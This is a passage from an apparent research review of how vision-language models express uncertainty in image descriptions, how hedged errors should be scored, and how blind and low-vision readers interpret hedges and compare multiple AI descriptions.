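Zhao and colleagues report better calibration on two hallucination tests with no loss of accuracy. However, they base their confidence targets on the amount of noise added to an image, without measuring how often the model is wrong. A model will not necessarily be right half the time at half the maximum noise, because a steak may still be recognizable under noise that would hide a fork. The method also teaches a model to doubt what is hard to see, but a model can invent a kettle in a sharp photo. The training may help there too, since one of the tests, POPE, includes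 questions about absent objects. But each question concerns a single object, so the results do not show whether the training would improve where a model hedges in a paragraph.

### Doubt that stays inside the model

A model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and these probabilities may contain information that its wording leaves out. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, July 2026) compared the probabilities with the wording in Qwen2-VL-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. The model had to identify the food in each of 100 photos from four options. Ferdous repeated the test with six kinds of image damage, such as blur and glare, at three strengths, and averaged the token probabilities in each answer.

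The model stated an average confidence of 87% to 90% in every condition. The table shows each signal's AUROC, which measures how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Images | Wrong answers out of about 100 | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Very low resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderate darkness | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
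| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe darkness | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The first row is based on a single wrong answer, so it is much less certain than the paper's narrow margins of error imply. The rows for blur, low resolution and moderate darkness are better evidence, although each is based on only seven or eight errors. In these conditions, token probability detected errors that the stated confidence missed.

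In severe darkness, the model's accuracy dropped to 22%, slightly worse than guessing, but its stated confidence was still 87%. Token probability also barely changed, and it was little better than chance at identifying errors. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the model answers, which is relevant to blind people, who may not notice that their photos are poorly lit.

The results for a second model, SmolVLM, were weaker. Its token probability scored between 0.54 and 0.96, depending on the condition. Even with the best prompt, it gave a readable confidence number in only one of five trial runs.

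#### The signal is weaker in descriptions

Token probability works much less well on the claims in a description. In *IntroConformal*, Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026) split five models' descriptions of everyday photos into claims and used GPT-4o to label which were true. They compared two internal signals. The first was the average probability of a claim's tokens when the model processed the claim again by itself. The second was the probability the model gave to "Yes" relative to "No" when asked whether the claim was true.

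| Model | AUROC: token probability | AUROC: "Yes" probability |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.61 | 0.70 |

The token results are probably weak partly because the same claim can be worded in many ways. A low probability may reflect uncertainty about what to call the mug, not about whether it is there. Wording varies much less when the model chooses an answer from four options.

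Asking the model about each claim separately works better, but still not well. Qwen3-VL gave "Yes" an average probability of 93% for true claims and 77% for false ones, so it tended to confirm its own mistakes.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues used the second signal to delete doubtful claims, setting the cutoff to limit the share of false claims among those left. For Qwen3-VL, the filter removed 79% of the false claims, but only about 12% of the claims it removed were false. Hedging those claims instead of deleting them would put a hedge on most errors, but also on many true details. In Model A's description, by comparison, 47% of the hedged claims are false.

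### Stated confidence barely depends on the reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which could help them judge how reliable the answer is. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether stated confidence depends on that reasoning. The tests used Qwen3-VL 4B and a version of it trained to improve calibration with the method from *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026). The trained version gives separate confidence scores for what it sees in the image and for its reasoning.

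In the first test, the researchers replaced the model's written account of what was in the image with a different one and kept the rest. The original model's confidence hardly changed in about 40% of cases, and the trained version's in 82% to 90%. Replacing the reasoning steps had more effect. Confidence hardly changed in about 20% of cases for the original model and 34% to 48% for the trained one.

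The second test hid increasing amounts of the written reasoning from the model. Confidence fell slightly as more text was hidden, but rose again when all of it was hidden.

The third test measured whether a model's confidence dropped after it wrote something like "wait" or "let me recheck", as it should have if the remark reflected real doubt. Such remarks appeared in 22.5% of the original model's reasoning texts and 57.2% of the trained model's. Neither model showed a consistent drop, and the original model's confidence changed by no more than two percentage points in 78.5% of cases.

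Training nevertheless improved the confidence scores on the standard measures. Averaged over ten tests, ECE fell from 0.43 to 0.12 and AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.76. The model may have learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, but not how to check each answer, which would fit both results. That would help a user decide which answers to trust, but it would help much less with a description, where every claim concerns the same image and the reader needs to know which detail is wrong.

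These experiments used small models and mostly math problems, so the pattern may differ in frontier models. They also tested confidence stated as percentages, and a model that gives poor percentages could still use hedging words more reliably. Work on text gives little reason to expect that, since *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that language models do not use hedging phrases consistently across sets of questions.

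### Scoring hedges claim by claim

To calculate a likelihood ratio for a real model, researchers would have to label every claim in its descriptions as true or false and as hedged or plain. A search in early December 2026 found no study that does this for long image descriptions.

In *UR²-MLLM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to connect hedges such as "may" with specific regions of a chest X-ray and to look at those regions again before finishing its report. They scored the reports on similarity to radiologists' wording and on clinical labels, but these scores don't show whether hedged findings were wrong more often than unhedged ones.

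*UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match in design, but it uses no images. The researchers asked ten models for paragraphs about people, companies, films, diseases and astronomical objects. Each request listed the facts to include and told the model to express uncertainty about anything it was unsure of. To find out what a model knew, they asked it for each fact separately five times and counted the fact as unknown if all five answers were wrong.

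| Model | Unknown facts marked uncertain | Uncertain facts that were unknown | Expected from random placement | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6.0% | 14% | 15% | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.0% | 8% | 25% | 0.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% | 32% | 25% | 1.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.8% | 40% | 23% | 2.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 4.0% | 58% | 51% | 1.3 |

The last two columns are approximate conversions of the published rates. They treat unknown facts the way the 100-claim example treats false ones.

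The models marked very few of the facts they didn't know, despite the instruction. Qwen2-7B has the highest score in the second column, but half the facts were unknown to it, so placing its doubts at random would have scored 51%. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet expressed doubt more often about facts they knew than about facts they didn't. None of the ten models had a ratio much above 2, compared with 8 for Model A.

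All of these models are old. The study also groups statements like "I am not sure", which are abstentions about one detail, with hedges. Newer text-only methods train models to rate their own output piece by piece. *LoVeC* (2025) has the model score each sentence from 0 to 10, and *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) has it give a probability for each claim. Rating each claim suits image descriptions better, since a hedge may cover only part of a sentence.

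A study with images would need many descriptions because false claims are scarce. At the error rates in *DetailVerifyBench*, collecting 100 errors would take about 290 captions of nature photos or 33 captions of film frames.

### How much should a hedged false claim count?

If an image has no cat, a grader could count "There appears to be a cat" as a full error, a partial error or no error. Under the SHEEP guidelines described earlier, graders ignore the hedge and judge the claim. Similarly, under one of the automatically generated grading rules in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), an answer that includes Mallorca in a list about Catalonia is wrong even with a hedge.

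*ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024), which measures invented objects in captions, uses the opposite rule. A language model lists the objects in a caption and marks the hedged ones "possibly", and the measure drops those before comparing the rest with the image. This is meant to avoid penalizing captions such as "a dog biting something, possibly a Frisbee". Yona and colleagues also separate hedged errors from confident ones, and would reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors. They add that the hedges must reflect the model's actual uncertainty about each answer.

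The table applies four rules to the 100-claim description, with two extra models for comparison. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Full error | No error | Half an error | Half an error, plus 0.1 for each hedged true claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Model A | 10 | 2 | 6 | 6.9 |
| Model B | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12 |
| Hedges everything | 10 | 0 | 5 | 14 |

If a hedged false claim counts as a full error, hedging doesn't improve a model's score, even when the hedges fall on the false claims. All four models therefore score 10. Training a model on this score would not reward it for warning readers.

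If a measure doesn't penalize hedged false claims, a model that hedges everything gets a perfect score. Measures based only on plain claims have the same weakness. In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculate factual accuracy as the share of plain claims that are true, so a model could reach 100% by stating one obvious fact and hedging the rest. They therefore also report how many of the model's expressions of doubt concern things it can't answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) points to a similar problem with abstention, since accuracy on attempted questions rewards abstaining, while accuracy on all questions rewards guessing.

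If a hedged error counts as half an error, hedging everything still beats Model A, 5 to 6, because hedging a true claim carries no penalty. The last column adds a penalty of 0.1 for doing so, and Model A then has the best score. OpenAI's ranking of outcomes includes a similar penalty, since it places a hedged right answer below a confident one.

The size of the charge determines when a hedge is worthwhile. If p is the chance that a claim is false, a hedge saves half an error with probability p and costs 0.1 with probability 1 − p. It pays when:

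0.5 × p > 0.1 × (1 − p), or p > 1/6

Under this rule, a model should hedge any claim that has more than about a 17% chance of being wrong. That threshold might suit a holiday photo, but it is far too high for the dose on a medicine label, so no single penalty suits every description. Unverifiable claims, such as the contents of the unlabeled jar, need to be counted separately.

Researchers could avoid choosing a penalty for hedges by publishing the counts of true and false claims, each with and without hedges. Readers could then work out both the likelihood ratio and the share of errors that carry a hedge. They need both because a model that makes ten false claims and hedges only one of them, and no true claims, has an infinite likelihood ratio but leaves nine errors unmarked.

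Even those two figures can improve when a model invents more details. If Model A added ten hedged inventions to its description, such as "possibly a giraffe", it would have hedged 18 of 20 false claims instead of 8 of 10, and its likelihood ratio would rise from 8 to 9. Evaluations that score hedging therefore also have to report the total number of false claims and coverage.

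## How do hedges and plain wording affect what readers believe?

A hedge usually makes readers less sure of the claim it qualifies, though the effect is often small. Evidence from blind and low-vision readers comes mainly from two studies, one on one-sentence captions and one on longer answers about photos. The larger controlled experiments on hedging use text without images.

### Explaining away a wrong caption

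MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, interviewed six blind people while they read Twitter with a screen reader. The researchers had set up an account with 14 tweets, each containing an image and a caption from Microsoft's captioning software. Six captions were mostly accurate, four left out something important, and four were completely wrong. Participants knew that a computer had written the captions and that some would be wrong. Many captions also included a warning, such as "I'm not really confident, but I think it's…".

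Hedges often failed to warn readers that a caption might be wrong. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton urged readers to prove wrong anyone who thought the best days were over. The photo showed Clinton walking onto a stage, but the caption tentatively described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant reconciled the caption with the tweet by supposing that the skateboarder was an older man. She said she normally had her daughter check a photo before she shared it, but she would probably have shared this one without checking.

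Another tweet was about why Italy isn't kinder to gay people. Its image showed two copies of Michelangelo's David with their arms around each other, but the caption tentatively described a person with a tennis racquet. One participant guessed that the tweet was about a gay tennis player. Another said he would understand if the racquet turned out to be a badminton racquet or a beach ball. He had noticed the caption's uncertainty but expected only a small error.

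The six interviews show that a reader can notice a hedge, know that captions are sometimes wrong, and still build a story around a false caption. Six interviews are too few to show how common this is.

### Four ways to word the same doubt

MacLeod and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 100 visually impaired Twitter users. Everyone read the same ten tweets and captions, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four ways of stating the software's confidence. Two used percentages: "There's an 80% chance that's…" or "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's…". The other two used words:

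| Software's confidence | Wording that stresses error | Wording that stresses correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 25% or less | "I have absolutely no idea but my best guess is…" | "I'm only sort of confident…" |
| 26% to 60% | "I'm not completely sure…" | "I'm pretty sure…" |
| 61% to 85% | "There's a small chance I could be wrong…" | "I'm really confident…" |
| Over 85% | "There's no way I'm wrong…" | "I'm absolutely sure…" |

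The wording made no significant difference to overall trust in the captions, which averaged 3.9 out of 5, but it did matter when a caption clashed with its tweet. Trust in those captions averaged 1.8 out of 3 with wording that stressed error and 2.0 with wording that stressed correctness. Their helpfulness for understanding the image was rated 3.4 and 3.8 out of 5, respectively. For captions that fitted their tweets, trust did not differ, and those with wording that stressed error were rated slightly more helpful (4.0 against 3.8). Percentages and words produced similar results.

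MacLeod and colleagues therefore recommend wording that stresses the chance of error. The advice is sensible, but the effects are small and less certain than the published statistics suggest. The reported ranks imply that the tests treated about 400 ratings as independent, although each person gave four of them. In the verbal versions, "I have absolutely no idea" expresses much more doubt than "I'm only sort of confident", so the wordings differ in strength as well as emphasis. Because every caption stated a level of confidence, the results cannot be used to compare hedged captions with plain ones.

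The level of stated confidence hardly affected trust, which averaged 2.0 out of 3 for captions with high confidence and 1.96 for those with low confidence (25% or less). Whether the caption fit the tweet made a slightly larger difference (2.0 against 1.9).

Whether a caption fit its tweet was a useful clue here, because all four captions that clashed with their tweets were at least partly wrong. But a wrong caption can also fit. The software assigned 94% confidence to a caption that described a photo in a Whole Foods tweet as a plate of food with broccoli. That suits a grocery chain, but the dish was pasta with pesto and basil.

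In long descriptions, how well a detail fits is probably a weaker clue to its accuracy, because models tend to hallucinate objects that belong in the scene, such as a kettle near a real stove. The captions in this experiment were also single sentences generated by very old software, so the results are better evidence about how readers handle doubt than about how they respond to current models.

### Long answers and short ones

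Huh and colleagues asked 20 blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people to judge fuller answers by GPT-4V, Gemini 1.0 Pro and human experts to questions from the VizWiz collection. The study compared judgments made with and without visual context, which was the photo itself for sighted participants and a brief description of it for blind and low-vision participants.

Participants ranked the three answers to each of 12 questions. They also rated 36 answers for relevance, helpfulness, clarity and plausibility, meaning how likely the answer was to be correct. Sighted people who could see the photo rated correctness instead of plausibility.

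Sighted people who saw the photos rated Gemini significantly lower on correctness and helpfulness, and explained that its answers contained wrong information. Blind and low-vision people rated plausibility high for all three sources, averaging 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. When GPT-4 compared the answers with crowd workers' short ones, Gemini also scored lowest, at 0.63, behind the experts at 0.71 and GPT-4V at 0.76.

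In interviews, the blind and low-vision participants said that detail and expressions of uncertainty both affected their trust. The extensive detail from GPT-4V and the experts made their answers seem more correct, but those answers also expressed doubt more often. Participants trusted Gemini's answers despite their brevity. The earlier counts of sentence types showed that Gemini rarely responded that it couldn't answer.

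This is a problem for any model whose descriptions disclose its limits. In the earlier cheese package example, readers might trust GPT-4V less because it couldn't read the date, and wrongly trust Gemini more because they never discover that its date was unsupported.

However, the ratings do not show that this happened overall. Blind and low-vision participants found all three sources similarly plausible, and every group ranked GPT-4V and the experts above Gemini. Participants seem to have given GPT-4V little credit for its greater accuracy, but that doesn't mean they trusted it less. The sources also differed in length, detail, accuracy and hedging, so the ratings can't isolate the effect of any one of these. Participants gave their own explanations in interviews, but these may not identify what changed their judgments.

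Some readers resisted caution for reasons unrelated to belief. Blind and low-vision participants knew they often took blurry photos, so they found GPT-4V's frequent remarks about blur repetitive. They accepted the remarks when these explained why the model could not answer.

### Does detail make an answer more convincing?

Huh and colleagues also asked eight blind or low-vision people to compare crowd workers' short answers with experts' long ones. The short answers average fewer than two words. Participants preferred the long answer in 75% of comparisons, although they tended to favor the short one for questions about a single attribute, such as the color of a T-shirt. They rated the long answers as more plausible (2.68 versus 2.38 out of 3) and much more helpful (2.65 versus 1.93).

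These ratings are consistent with the interviews, but they do not prove that detail itself creates trust. The experts spent much longer on each answer than the crowd workers did, so the long answers may have deserved more trust. To isolate the effect of detail, researchers would need to compare readers' trust in descriptions that have the same share of false claims but different numbers of claims.

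Wording can change how detailed a caption seems. In MacLeod and colleagues' experiment, low-confidence captions describing the same things scored 2.0 out of 3 for detail when the wording stressed the chance of error and 1.8 when it stressed the chance of being correct.

If detail raises trust regardless of accuracy, long descriptions carry an extra risk, because the added claims bring more errors and also make the whole description more convincing. For example, the license plate that Gemini-3-Pro invented, "BYR 3342", looks as if it could only have been read off a car.

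### How far should trust fall?

Lower trust in a hedged claim is often the right response. A reader who knows only that 10 of Model A's 100 claims in the previous section are false should give every claim a 90% chance of being true. A reader who also knows how Model A hedges should give the 17 hedged claims a 53% chance and the 83 plain ones a 97.6% chance. The average does not change:

0.17 × 53% + 0.83 × 97.6% ≈ 90%

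Well-placed hedges should therefore lower readers' trust in the hedged claims and raise it in the rest. Readers should trust the whole description less only if they learn from the hedges that the model is less accurate than they had assumed.

By this standard, the blind and low-vision participants were right to be less sure of a detail that GPT-4V had marked as doubtful. They would have been wrong to trust its plain statements less because of that doubt, unless it signaled a problem with the whole photo, such as severe blur. Huh and colleagues collected ratings for whole answers, so the ratings cannot distinguish these two reactions.

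### Does doubt spread to plain statements?

Readers sometimes flag a claim because of its wording. In Chen, Iyer and Pavel's study of image descriptions, readers flagged 24 claims, 5 of them because the wording was tentative. The best evidence on whether such doubt spreads to plain statements comes from an experiment without images.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 online workers in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three of four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. One of these groups saw only plain answers. The other two saw hedges on a random half of the answers, written in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonally for the other ("It's unclear, but it seems like").

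The table separates hedged from plain answers within each group. The last two columns show how often participants' own final answers were right.

| Answers shown | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | Participant right when AI right | Participant right when AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges in any answer | 81% | 3.95 | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group: plain | 80% | 3.88 | 92% | 44% |
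| First-person group: hedged | 73% | 3.44 | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal group: plain | 85% | 3.95 | 95% | 33% |
| Impersonal group: hedged | 71% | 3.65 | 83% | 48% |
| No AI | – | – | 78% | 65% |

Both groups that saw hedges were less confident in hedged answers, while their confidence in plain answers stayed close to that of the group that saw no hedges. Kim and colleagues did not directly test the difference in confidence in plain answers, and the estimates come from separate statistical models. Still, they provide little evidence that hedging some answers made the plain ones less believable. The first-person group may have benefited from becoming a little more wary overall, since it did better than the no-hedge group even when a wrong answer was plain (44% against 33%).

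First-person hedges made participants less willing to use the system (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges), even though they hardly changed ratings of its trustworthiness. One participant called the system "very non-committal". Impersonal hedges did not reduce willingness (3.36).

This may be because the two groups explained the AI's doubt differently. About 21% of the first-person group attributed it to the AI's limits, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. "Appears to be" is an impersonal hedge, so it may put readers off less than "I'm not sure".

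The first-person group got 73% of all questions right, compared with 64% in the group without hedges, even though the hedges gave no information about which answers were wrong. The hedges probably helped by prompting people to look elsewhere. Participants in the first-person group reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of plain ones. Looking elsewhere was bound to help, because the AI was wrong half the time and people who answered without it got 74% right.

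A blind person cannot search the web to find out what is on their own stove, and other ways of checking take effort. Most claims in a current model's description are true, so randomly placed hedges would mainly lead readers to check claims that are already correct.

Kim and colleagues studied separate answers to separate questions, and doubt might spread more easily between claims about the same photo. MacLeod and colleagues' results don't settle whether it does, because each of their captions came with a different tweet. A direct test could give each blind reader one of two versions of the kitchen description, one that hedges only the cat and one that hedges nothing. If readers of the first version were less sure about the blue mug, doubt about the cat would have spread to the mug.

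### When readers learn the truth

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in a much larger experiment. Each of 5,151 US adults saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Most screenshots included a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or advice to double-check.

People rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62. Low-confidence answers still averaged well above the middle of the scale, even though the chatbot's confidence was only 30% when shown as a percentage. The type of confidence cue made no significant difference.

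Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was right. Trust fell by an average of 1.42 points when the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 when it was right. Across all answers, trust fell more when the chatbot had shown high confidence (0.57 points) than low confidence (0.41). False confidence therefore reduces trust, but mainly once people learn that the answer was wrong.

Blind readers often do not find out that a description is wrong. Someone who is wrongly told that a kettle is on the burner, and never reaches for it, has no reason to trust the model less. Because a hedge lowers trust somewhat right away and an unhedged hallucination may not lower it at all, user feedback can favor plain wording even when hedges would have been useful.

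#### Marking the exact words

Hedges can show which detail is doubtful, but marking it precisely does not always make readers more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people AI answers to eight medical questions, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw it marked for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning, or for each word, with doubtful words shaded red.

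People who saw uncertainty marked by shading on individual words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no uncertainty (73% against 67%). People who saw uncertainty marked for each reasoning step searched the web less often (25% against 34%). Accuracy did not improve in any group.

One possible explanation is that readers assumed the unshaded words were reliable. The shading was also a poor guide to errors. It used token probabilities, which can reflect doubt about phrasing, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select answers for which the uncertainty signals worked well. Color shading differs from hedging in words, and a screen reader would not convey it without extra labeling. But if a model hedges three details in a description, a reader may similarly assume that it has checked the rest.

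### The same hedge, different probabilities

Even readers who notice a hedge may disagree about how much doubt it expresses. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools earlier studies of people and gives average probabilities of 38% for "possibly", 59% for "somewhat likely" and 85% for "very likely".

However, people differ widely around the average. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), they use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. A reader at the low end who sees "possibly a cat" in a description would expect no cat, while one at the high end would expect a cat.

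People agree more on the order of these expressions. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people gave probabilities for 14 expressions, and the overall estimates rose steadily as the expressions became more confident. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) lists five expressions that people interpret consistently enough for standard scales in medicine and intelligence work: "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Given the wide range above for "possible", a standard scale would still need to define it for readers.

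Small changes in wording can also affect whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers 4% of the time when they opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase. With so few, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be chance, though the gap between 4% and 96% is too large to be.

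That effect is far stronger than in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where people still agreed with 73% of the answers that began with a first-person hedge. The two measures differ, since a person can reach the same answer as the AI without relying on it. The hedges differ too, and Kim and colleagues' participants saw a full explanation with linked sources, which may have outweighed a few words of doubt at the start. Readers may find a hedge in the middle of a long, detailed description just as easy to discount.

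*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* also cites findings that people assign a higher probability to the same expression when the event it describes is common or has severe consequences. Readers might therefore think "possibly a towel" on an oven door is more likely than "possibly a cat" by the sink, even if the model had equally strong evidence for both. They might also think "possibly a lit burner" is more likely because a lit burner is dangerous, which would be a useful bias in a kitchen.

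Confidence percentages, like verbal hedges, are ambiguous. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people. Some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was right. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked. For a description with 100 claims, "85% confident" could mean an 85% chance that all are true, or that about 15 are false.

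## Can readers find hallucinations by comparing several descriptions?

Comparing descriptions helps readers notice some errors, but it often does not tell them which version is right, and it cannot reveal a mistake that all the descriptions share. In the main experiment on this question, blind and low-vision people flagged more than four times as many claims when they had nine descriptions of an image instead of one. They also trusted the descriptions less.

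### How blind people check descriptions now

For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people about how they check apps that identify objects, read text and describe scenes. Many had learned an app's weaknesses by testing it on things they already knew. One tried Be My AI in a familiar bar, and it named brands that the bar did not sell.

Participants also used touch and sound. One could tell cans of beans, corn and tomatoes apart by shaking them. When an app described a package as "possibly ice pop or possibly ice cream bar", another participant felt through the wrapping that it was corn on the cob. Someone else asked Be My AI for the extension number of an office phone, then dialed the number and reached the school counselor instead.

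These checks are strong because they do not depend on a model, but they work only when the object is within reach, and only for some details. In the kitchen example from the first section, a person could feel the mug's shape but not its color.

Readers can catch other errors using what they already know. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 blind users of Be My AI through a lab session and ten days of everyday use, collecting 418 interactions. One participant asked for the expiration date on a bag of salad and was told February 2024, which she knew was too long ago. But a few participants accepted wrong answers about things that were hard to check, such as microwave panels and washing machine knobs.

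Prior knowledge can also make readers doubt a true detail. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants was surprised when Be My AI mentioned a vending machine in a school staff room, because they had never come across one there before. A coworker confirmed that the machine was there.

For important matters, people often turn to someone who can see. One of the six people interviewed for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a human volunteer if the AI is "acting weird" about a document or money. A sighted helper can look at the image directly, but one isn't always available, and some documents are private.

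### Checking one AI answer against another

Asking the same app again takes the least effort. When Be My AI gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, a participant asked whether the price was $69.99, and the app then gave the correct price. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues warn that the new answer may have come from the participant's correction rather than the photo. But when one of Alharbi and colleagues' participants asked whether the "hiking pole" in a photo was a white cane, Be My AI kept calling it a hiking pole. A neutral question, such as "What is the price?", would be a better check because it doesn't suggest an answer.

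Retaking the photo gives the model new evidence. One of Sakib and colleagues' participants takes three or four pictures from different angles and believes the answer if the app says "bottle" three times. In the Be My AI diaries, additional photos resolved 66% of the cases where the needed information was missing or unreadable. But people often blame their own photography for errors, as several of Sakib and colleagues' participants did, so they may keep retaking a photo when the model is the problem.

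Another participant scans a product's barcode first and then checks whether the AI's description matches the result. This is a better comparison than a second photo because identifying the product from its barcode doesn't require interpreting the picture.

Trying a second app can reveal a possible error without showing which description, if either, is correct. One participant photographed a room with TapTapSee and Seeing AI and got conflicting answers. One app mentioned a clock and the other a hat, and the participant could not tell whether either was right.

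These strategies miss many errors even when there is little to check. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024), blind and low-vision people used an app that recognized 15 objects and answered "Don't know" when its confidence was low. Chen, Iyer and Pavel cite this study as evidence that blind people identify only about half of object recognition errors. A long description may contain dozens of claims to check, rather than the single claim in an object label.

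### Nine descriptions instead of one

Chen, Iyer and Pavel built a tool that compares descriptions automatically, and tested it with 15 blind and low-vision people who already used AI descriptions. They chose nine images likely to produce conflicting answers, six from VizWiz and three from Reddit. Three tested known weaknesses of the models, such as reading numbers off a map. Three were poor-quality photos, and three called for an opinion, such as whether an outfit matched.

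Every participant worked through all nine images, three in each of these conditions:

- one description;
- a list of nine descriptions, three each from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all written for the same prompt;
- a merged description and a summary, which Gemini 2.5 Pro produced from the same nine descriptions.

The merged description kept conflicting versions side by side. In one example, a coffee table has a marble top in all three GPT-4o descriptions and two of Gemini's, a glass top in all three of Claude's, and a wooden top in one of Gemini's. The summary listed what the models agreed on, where they disagreed, and what only one of them mentioned.

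Participants had up to four minutes per image to flag claims that seemed false, unverifiable or opinionated. The researchers then checked the flagged claims against the images. Each column of the table covers 45 readings.

| | One description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Correct flags: false claims | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Correct flags: unverifiable claims | 11 | 27 | 28 |
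| Mistaken flags | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Flags on opinions | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Irrelevant comments | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Perceived reliability (1–7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants caught a false claim in at most one reading out of six when they had one description, but they caught 1.4 false claims per reading with the merged version.

Before the experiment, participants rated the reliability of AI descriptions in general at 4.56 out of 7. They then gave single descriptions of deliberately difficult images an average of 5.78. The two questions were not identical, but the gap suggests that people can doubt AI in general and still trust a particular description.

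All but one participant preferred seeing variations to a single description, and 11 ranked the summary first. Thirteen found the list too much to process. Screen readers present text in sequence, so a listener has to remember the earlier descriptions. If each description had 200 words, a listener would need a speech rate of 450 words per minute to hear all nine once in four minutes. That may be why the list led to fewer flags than the merged version, even though both came from the same descriptions.

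### What made readers suspicious

When participants saw only one description, they based 13 of their 24 flags on missing detail, 5 on tentative wording, 4 on past experience with such models, and 2 on other reasons. One participant objected that a description of some medication left out the dosage, and another that a chart description did not mention the x-axis. Missing detail is a poor clue to hallucination, because a hallucination full of specific details would not arouse this suspicion.

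Wording was also a poor guide to accuracy. One participant trusted the description of a graph about alcohol references in Taylor Swift's lyrics because it "sounded more factual", without words like "perhaps". Chen and colleagues note that the descriptions of this image were among those with the most factual errors.

Another participant noticed that a description said an object "appears to be" a baseball card but then plainly stated that it was from the Phillies, and wanted to know why the first claim was hedged. A human caption for the same photo names a Padres player, so the model was apparently right that the object was a baseball card but wrong about the team.

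When readers had several descriptions, they relied almost entirely on inconsistency. It was the reason for 97 of the 101 flags with the list and 112 of the 118 with the merged version, even though the descriptions still contained tentative and vague wording. Inconsistency is a better clue than tone because if one description has a bed where another has a couch, at least one of them is probably wrong.

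Disagreement between descriptions can also show readers what to check another way. When models disagreed about whether a medicine bottle was square or round, one participant pointed out that anyone holding the bottle could tell.

### Better judgment or more skepticism?

Correct flags on false or unverifiable claims rose from 18 with the single description to 91 with the merged version, while mistaken flags rose from 5 to 13. The share of flags that were correct was 78% with the single description, 80% with the list and 88% with the merged version. This increase could be a sign of better judgment rather than just more skepticism, which would lead readers to flag more claims of every kind, including true ones. But the 78% is based on only 23 flags, so the difference may be chance.

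The share of correct flags could also rise without readers judging any better. Correct details tend to match across descriptions, while errors often differ. If three descriptions all mention a blue mug but give three different wrong counts of the lemons, merging them leaves one true claim and three false ones. Even flags placed at random would then be correct more often than with a single description.

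Nine descriptions also contain more errors to find than one. Chen and colleagues did not count all the false claims in each condition, so the share that readers caught is unknown. Flags on false claims rose ninefold with the merged version, from 7 to 63. If the single descriptions were typical, nine would contain at most nine times as many different false claims, since some errors may be repeated. Readers of the merged version therefore probably caught at least as large a share as readers of one description. With the list, flags on false claims rose only sixfold, so the share could have gone up or down. Both comparisons are very uncertain because they depend on the 7 flags in the single condition.

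Finding a contradiction is also easier than resolving it. Participants could flag many errors just by pointing to disagreements that the summary had already labeled. Those labels are useful in practice because they warn the reader. But a reader who sees a dose of 6 mg in one description and 8 mg in another still doesn't know which is right, and the experiment did not test whether participants could choose correctly.

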